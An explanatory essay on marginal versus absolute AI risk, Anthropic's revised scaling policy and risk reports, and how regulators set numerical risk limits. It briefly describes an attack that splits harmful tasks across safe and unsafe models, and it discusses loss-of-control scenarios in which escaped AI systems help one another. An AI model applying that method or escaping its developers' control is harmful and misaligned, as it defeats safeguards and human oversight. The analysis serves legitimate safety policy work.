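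The first is difficult because companies struggle to classify even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A company assessing a rival's model may have access only to published test results and marketing, which can be exaggerated.

An evaluator may not know that a relevant comparison model exists. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appears to be more powerful than the company's best released models. The published figures don't settle how much more powerful it is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, or about a month of normal progress. But on a test of finding the causes of past technical problems at the company, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3%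 for Claude Mythos 5.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and two companies can achieve the same protection by different methods. An outsider who tests a chatbot sees how it answers, but may not see the monitoring that gets a user banned a day later.

A company can even be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing for eleven months from conversations with contractors whom outside firms had hired to give feedback on the models. The traffic carried a label for internal use, according to Mowshowitz, and involved about 50,000 people. If Anthropic could miss this in its own systems for so long, a rival could hardly have known whether the filters were on.

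A company under pressure to release has an incentive to believe that its rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weak and that its own remain strong. Errors in these beliefs would all make weaker safeguards look more acceptable, so they would not cancel out.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The third claim, that total risk would hardly change, is more plausible for some harms than for others. It is most plausible for misuse, because a person who already has all the help they need gains nothing from a second source of the same help. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues set out three conditions for this to hold:

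- People who want to cause harm know about the rival's unsafe model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Suppose 100 people want help with a serious crime. A rival has released an open model that would help all of them, and the invented chatbot from the first section is equally capable but refuses. If all 100 know about the open model and can run it, removing the chatbot's safeguards doesn't increase the number who get help. But if only 70 know about it, and 20 of those can't get it to work on their computers, then only 50 get help, and removing the safeguards could double that number to 100.

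The first two conditions probably hold for skilled groups, who follow new models closely and can afford the hardware. These conditions are less likely to hold for an impulsive amateur who asks whichever chatbot is already on their phone. A popular chatbot with weak safeguards could therefore do more harm than an obscure one with no safeguards.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues consider the third condition unlikely to hold. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed why in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). An attacker can break a task into parts, give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and give the openly harmful but easy parts to a weak model that doesn't. An attacker can also combine models that are good at different things.

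Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose one safeguard lowers the invented chatbot's rate of seriously harmful answers from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Removing it would raise the weekly total from 2,000 to 20,000. The increase would be the same even if a rival of the same size had removed its own safeguard a year ago, because the rival's harmful answers go to its own users. The 18,000 extra answers are a marginal harm by any baseline that includes the chatbot as it is now.

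In the earlier case, the chatbot closes and its users move to an equally bad rival, so the company's decision does not change how many harmful answers people receive. If the company instead relaxes its protections against suicide or bad medical advice, its users stay and the answers get worse. A company that cites its rivals' failures as a reason to relax these protections is confusing the two decisions.

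Loss-of-control risks, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them, could grow faster than the number of models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of one model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the risks are independent, a second such model would roughly double the total risk, to 1.99%, and ten would bring it to 9.6%. The total could be higher if escaped systems helped one another, for example by exchanging code.

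Independence is a strong assumption, however. AI companies use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect all their models. If two models fail in exactly the same circumstances, the second adds no risk, and the total is still 1%. For two models that do not interact, the combined risk is between 1% and 1.99%. A shared flaw would still be worrying, because a careful company could not protect itself by avoiding its rivals' mistakes.

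Weaker safeguards could also spread from company to company. If one company relaxes its safeguards, several others might do so at the same time, which would let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. Or each company might weaken its safeguards slightly, in a way that looks reasonable by itself. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues add that a company that introduces a safeguard and later removes it may be easier to sue, because it can no longer claim that it did not foresee the danger.

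### Anthropic's case for looking at the whole industry

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its competitor clause. Its older policy had committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did, unless it invoked the clause. The new policy starts from the claim that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protection would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

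In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave some more practical reasons. Its tests had become too ambiguous to persuade governments or other companies that a threshold had been crossed, and federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

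The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing filters and access controls or replace them with something at least as strong. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that every developer should make a strong argument that its models do not make such attacks significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

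It also contains commitments that depend on competitors, but they work in the opposite direction from the old clause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay development until it does. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though it may not delay development to do so.

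*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, by Williams and Freund, explains how this reversal changes the default. The old policy began with a high level of future protection, which Anthropic could lower if others failed to match it. The new one begins with a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the default then stays in place, and it is now the lower standard. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

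Williams and Freund were critical at first, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They came to view the change more favourably after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the old clause to avoid pausing. The second option would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They would rather a company admit that it may not pause than maintain a commitment it is unlikely to honour.

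The argument about the whole industry is strong against the claim that a pause by one company would make everyone safe, but weaker as a case that a pause would achieve nothing. As Williams and Freund point out, a company that stopped work at great cost would send a believable signal that the danger was serious, which could push governments to act. A marginal analysis that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed omits that effect. Williams and Freund also argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should do more to promote binding regulation.

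### Two kinds of risk in one report

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses each danger in two ways. The "marginal" risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers. The "absolute" risk is what the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

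That second definition is unusual, because it describes a hypothetical industry and not the real one. Suppose there are five developers. Anthropic's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and those of each of the other four have a 5% chance, all independent. (These numbers are invented.)

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic adds to the other four | 0.8 percentage points |
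| Risk if all five were like Anthropic | 4.9% |
| Actual risk from all five | 19.4% |

The middle figure is a useful test of a company's own conduct because other companies' failings don't improve it. A company that releases a dangerous model into a market full of dangerous models would have a low marginal risk but still do badly on this measure. But a reader who takes 4.9% for the actual risk would be far too optimistic.

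The February report rated the risk from sabotage by AI systems as very low but not negligible, and Anthropic believed this held for both marginal and absolute risk. The report rated the risk from automated research as very low and the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new types of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

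METR (2026), a research organisation that Anthropic asked to review the section on automated research, found significant problems with the rigour of the argument and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. When a company reports two measures instead of one, readers learn more only if the evidence behind them is sound.

The August report again covered both marginal and absolute risk. According to Mowshowitz, it rated the overall risk as low for misalignment (AI systems acting on harmful aims of their own), automated research and biological weapons. The misalignment rating had been very low in February. Axios reports that Anthropic raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents, but Mowshowitz quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The company's confidence in the evidence for the models' safety may have changed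 more than the evidence itself.

No published scale defines how much higher "low" is than "very low". Mowshowitz would have called the misalignment risk medium, and found some of the arguments for the company's rating weaker than expected. Mowshowitz also reports that a later passage describes risk from February as low in retrospect, so part of the apparent rise could be a correction rather than a change in the models.

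The August report puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new type of biological weapon at up to 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, and estimates that the damage would be at least ten times that of COVID-19. It also says that a 1% yearly chance of another event like COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% chance of something ten times as bad would mean twice as much. If a model raised that chance by a tenth, to 0.22%, it would add tens of billions of dollars in expected damage a year, even though most people would call the change small.

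The policy sets extra requirements for using marginal risk as a justification. They apply if Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what role that comparison played in its decision, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the decision.

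This makes it harder for Anthropic to excuse its own risks by pointing to its rivals, but still allows the argument. Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and so whether most of these duties apply. In February it found the risks low, so it did not need the procedure.

### Can everyone be excused at once?

Critics in online debates about AI safety raise a more basic objection that marginal reasoning can excuse every developer at once. In one calculation, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and a 10% chance of making that AI safe. The first to build one determines the outcome, because a safe AI would prevent dangerous ones from appearing later.

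| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three can correctly say that leaving would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. If all three left, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. The three marginal figures add up to less than a tenth of that, so more than nine-tenths of the risk would be attributed to nobody. This is the same problem as the two polluters and the lake, except that the harm is extinction rather than dead fish.

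When risks are small and there are only a few leading developers, each one's marginal risk is roughly its fair share of the total. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds almost a third of it. Defenders of the objection sometimes assume that this holds at any level of risk, and argue that each developer's marginal risk should be perhaps a third or a tenth of the total, which is still far too high. In the table, however, the third developer adds much less than a third because the first two have already made disaster very likely, so marginal risk is most misleading when the total risk is highest.

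One reply is that the developers use similar methods, so if one succeeds in building such an AI, the others probably could too. In the extreme case, where either all three succeed or none does, a single developer already creates the whole 72% risk, and the second and third add nothing. This makes the excuse stronger, although the danger from a world with even one developer is as great as before.

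Another reply is that nobody should want to run a project with a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff. Developers who accepted these numbers would gladly stop as long as the others did, so they would need reliable coordination more than punishments. This seems right for the numbers in the table, but real developers disagree widely about the risk, and one that puts its own chance of disaster at 1% may see no reason to stop.

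Developers can also answer that they are in the race to improve its outcome. The same calculation can test this claim. Suppose two developers are already competing, each with a 10% chance of making its AI safe, and a more careful third considers joining. Its entry raises the chance that somebody builds the AI, but if anyone does, the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of building it first. To avoid raising the risk, the newcomer would need about a 19% chance of making its own AI safe, nearly twice that of its rivals. With a 50% chance, it would reduce the risk from 86.4% to about 76%.

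This assumes the newcomer does not change how the other two behave. If more competition made them hurry, and their chance of making an AI safe fell from 10% to 5%, the newcomer would need about a 29% chance to break even.

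## In what units do regulators and safety engineers set acceptable risk?

Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors have set numerical limits on absolute risk for decades, though in several different units. These limits define how much risk is too much, which a comparison with rival systems cannot show. Most AI rules still have no such limit.

### The risk to one person

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. Under the guidelines in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for almost all workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company may run the risk only if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably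 practicable.

HSE admits that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in construction, the risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. An average risk can also look acceptable when the harm does not. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the lowest of the three figures. But in a population of nearly 60 million, that meant about 40 deaths a year. Tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks were at higher risk, so HSE still enforced the rules firmly.

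### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* explains that two operators working in the same spot each face the same risk as one working alone, but the risk to the group is higher. Regulators therefore also look at societal risk, which is how often events kill N or more people.

Under HSE's limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a political judgement about one place, a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after safety improvements.

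To compare a site with such a limit, engineers draw a frequency–number (FN) curve. They list the possible accidents and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each number of deaths N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least N people. They then plot these totals against N, usually on logarithmic scales, and check whether the curve rises above the limit.

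HSE published its limit as a single point. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends that point into a line with a slope of −1, so the allowed frequency halves each time the number of deaths doubles. The table applies this line to an invented chemical plant with three possible accidents.

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly chance of this accident | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths | Limit |
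|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 500 |
| Fire | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Gas cloud | 50 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The plant stays within the limit for 5 and 20 deaths but exceeds it for 50.

Countries draw the line in very different places. Dutch guidance long used a slope of −2, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 or more. At 100 deaths, the Dutch limit was 1,000 times as strict as the British one.

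### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose 10,000 people live near the invented plant. Its three accidents cause an expected 0.0215 deaths a year, so the average resident's annual risk of death is about 1 in 465,000. Even a resident with ten times that risk is well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. The plant therefore passes the individual test, even though it fails the societal one. If another 10,000 people move into the same area, nobody's individual risk changes, but each accident kills about twice as many people.

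A remote plant can instead fail the individual test and pass the societal one. If it has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing the couple in the only house nearby, each of them faces five times the individual limit. But the British line allows an accident with two deaths once in 200 years, which is ten times as often.

HSE treated the two failures differently. In its guidance, it told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, and to look for cheap voluntary improvements instead.

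Harm can also pass both tests because it is scattered. Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the invented chatbot's harmful answers leads to a death. The chatbot then causes 52 deaths a year, but the average user's risk is only about 1 in 1.9 million, and no single event kills 50 people. A regulator using the individual test would detect the problem only by looking at the people in danger instead of the average user. For example, if the same 500 users received all the harmful answers, each would have about a 1 in 10 chance of dying that year.

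### Flight hours and reactor-years

Aircraft regulators set limits per flight hour. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article.

Aviation regulators derived the limit for each type of serious system failure by dividing up a total. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. That suggested a target of one accident from system failure per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures of this severity and allotted each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

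The limit applies to the risk per flight hour, not the total number of accidents. If airlines flew 80 million hours a year and every aircraft only just met the target of one accident in 10 million hours, there would be eight accidents a year, and 16 if flying doubled. Real aircraft do much better than this, but a per-hour limit doesn't require them to become safer as traffic grows.

Nuclear regulators use the reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. A common target for existing reactors is that damage to the core, where the fuel is, should occur no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. For the owner of one reactor, that sounds like an event that will never happen. The world has about 440 reactors, however, and if each only just met the target, the expected number of core-damage events would be:

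440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 a year, or about one in 23 years

The chance of at least one event in any decade would be 36%. If the number of reactors tripled and the target stayed the same, there would be one event about every eight years. To limit the whole world to one event in 1,000 years, regulators would have to hold each of today's reactors to a 1 in 440,000 chance per year.

The historical rate depends on the unit too. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three famous core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Fukushima damaged three cores, so counting damaged cores instead gives about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Neither rate measures public harm, because a strong containment building can keep most of the radioactive material inside, as it did at Three Mile Island.

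### A limit for each model or each company

The same fleet effect would apply to AI. Suppose a regulator allows each advanced model a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. One model at that limit would cause a catastrophe every 1,000 years on average. If 50 models were in use, each at the limit and with independent risks, every company would be following the rule, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9% a year, or about one every 20 years.

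One advantage of a yearly limit per model over a limit per query is that it gets stricter as use grows. If people use a model three times as much, its risk per query must fall by about two-thirds to stay within the limit. But a company can get around the limit by dividing its service among several models, each with its own allowance. A limit per company prevents this, though every new company still adds to the total risk allowed.

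A regulator could instead start from a total acceptable risk and divide it, as aircraft regulators did. If the public will accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk from all advanced AI, each of 50 models could be allowed a risk of 1 in 50,000. The regulator would then need to know how many models there will be. Engineers can list the critical failures of an aircraft design before it flies, and reactors are easy to count, but it is much less clear whether an adapted copy of an open model counts as a new model.

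Measuring risk per flight hour also assumes that a failure usually affects one aircraft at a time. But a faulty update to a chatbot reaches all its users at once, so the chatbot could have an excellent safety record per hour of use until one day when thousands of people are harmed. A limit on the size and frequency of such events would address this danger more directly than a limit on harm per hour.

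### What AI rules count

AI rules use several different units, and few of them include a probability.

| Rule | Unit | Limit | What can grow without breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The number of smaller incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | One model | Risk tiers that each company defines | The number of models and companies |
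| Capability thresholds | One model | Abilities described in words | The number of users and models |
| xAI's 2025 limits | One test question | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; fewer than 1 in 2 dishonest answers | The number of questions people ask |

SB 53's figures define a "catastrophic risk", and the largest developers must explain how they manage such risks. The definition, quoted in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. HSE's societal limit also begins at about 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years, whereas SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A hundred incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

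Reaching the threshold would not automatically break the law either. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company with a weak framework therefore has fewer commitments it could be fined for violating.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it must set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, justify them, and add safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail. The companies define these thresholds mainly by what a model can do. The Code sets no common numerical threshold, so two companies could both comply while accepting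 very different risks.

Most companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies' policies treat cyberattacks. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

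OpenAI's threshold is the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Google DeepMind's could depend on use, but without a figure for "severe scale", nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. The number of users can matter later, when companies have added safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk allows a release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second kind of threshold for this decision. At this step, Meta considers whether it would release the model openly or only to a limited group.

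This second threshold is also usually a matter of judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

### The limits that xAI published and removed

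xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, was an exception in 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

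These limits were easy to check but very loose. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the invented chatbot's messages asks for restricted information, which is 20,000 a week. A model just inside the first limit would answer almost 1,000 of these requests a week, and if use tripled it could answer almost 3,000 and still meet the limit. A model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the second limit.

The Future of Life Institute found that neither limit was tied to a particular threat or safeguard. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. This criticism is fair for catastrophic risk, about which refusal rates of any kind provide little evidence.

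xAI kept both limits when it revised the framework in December 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, still reported how often the model responded to harmful requests. But the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), contains neither number. xAI now says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, assigns risks to tiers, adds safety margins and makes an overall judgement. Probability and severity are more relevant to safety than an answer rate on a test. However, xAI has not published the level at which it would refuse to release a model, so outsiders have lost a weak limit they could check and gained a better principle they cannot.

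### Proposals for numerical limits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company might promise that its system will not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This would make the values behind a decision visible. But a company can test what a model does much more easily than it can estimate what people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models.

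Anterola and colleagues attempted this for cyberattacks. They measure harm in dollars of expected damage per year, which lets them compare thresholds that companies word differently. Like the earlier models of cybercrime, theirs multiplies the number of attacks by success rate and damage. It then subtracts the damage expected without AI and applies a factor for how the company releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open release.

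Their example uses abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to about 1.5% of the public level, which implies that fully public access would add about $67 billion in damage a year. They chose most of the inputs and say the figures are illustrative.

The paper takes its $1 billion yearly limit from SB 53, but acknowledges that the law applies that figure to a single incident. A million frauds of $1,000 each in one year would reach the paper's limit, though none would come close to SB 53's.

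The first trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed a full 32-step simulated attack on a company network. No model before 2026 had done so, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To avoid reacting to a fluke, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success meets this requirement, however many attempts fail. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would therefore trigger the rule in about 10% of ten-attempt tests and 63% of 100-attempt tests. They want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, and that number would partly determine how strict the rule is.

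### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well enough to apply them. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on pump and valve failures, while AI developers mostly have expert opinion about events that have never happened. The threats also include people who adapt to defences. According to the OECD article, participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit stressed how difficult it would be to copy the limits used for aircraft and reactors.

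Anterola and colleagues' own work supports the objection for biological weapons, where they tried the same method and found too little evidence to set a defensible limit. HSE also warns that numerical estimates can mislead when used alone, even for the industries it knows well.

Supporters such as Stelling and colleagues reply that a company that chooses its safeguards without a stated limit has still decided how much risk to take, but outsiders cannot see what it decided. Other industries have also had to work with poor data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that nuclear engineers also use structured methods for combining expert judgements. When HSE lacks good data, it constructs plausible scenarios and makes cautious assumptions about them.

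Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough for a decision. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and experts' estimates for a model range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The estimates differ by a factor of 100, but all of them are over the limit. If they ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a decision would require a further rule, such as that the whole range must be below the limit. Uncertain estimates are therefore useful when the risk is far from the limit or when past losses provide some data, as they do for cybercrime. They are much less useful for a new kind of catastrophe with a risk close to the limit.

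There is also no agreed limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related events and update them as evidence arrives, but acknowledges that no criteria are widely accepted for when a risk becomes intolerable. Better estimates would not settle where to set the limit, just as calculations alone did not settle what was tolerable at Canvey Island.

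### What expected harm can hide

Expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues use as their common unit, is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose one AI model helps criminals commit a million frauds of $1,000 each every year. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion collapse, and otherwise does no damage. Both have an expected harm of $1 billion a year. An insurer could cover the frauds from its premiums, but the collapse would probably bankrupt it. A regulator that watched the second model for 20 years would have a 98% chance of seeing no harm.

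The problem with counting expected deaths is most serious for risks of human extinction. A 1 in 8 million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, fewer than die on Britain's roads. But people can learn from road accidents and make cars safer, while nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE came to prefer expected deaths as the measure of risk, because researchers had questioned whether a death in a large accident should count for more than a death in a small one. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, because society could still respond after even the worst accident. In its broader policy, HSE also considers some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

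*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than the expected harm. An FN curve shows this for deaths. A regulator could cap the expected harm from a model and also limit the yearly chance that it causes more than 50 deaths, more than 10,000 and more than a million.

Researchers have begun to collect estimates that could help to draw such curves for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how likely each risk was to cause harm at each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. The right-hand end of any such curve would be the least reliable, because there are no past disasters of that kind to check the estimates against.
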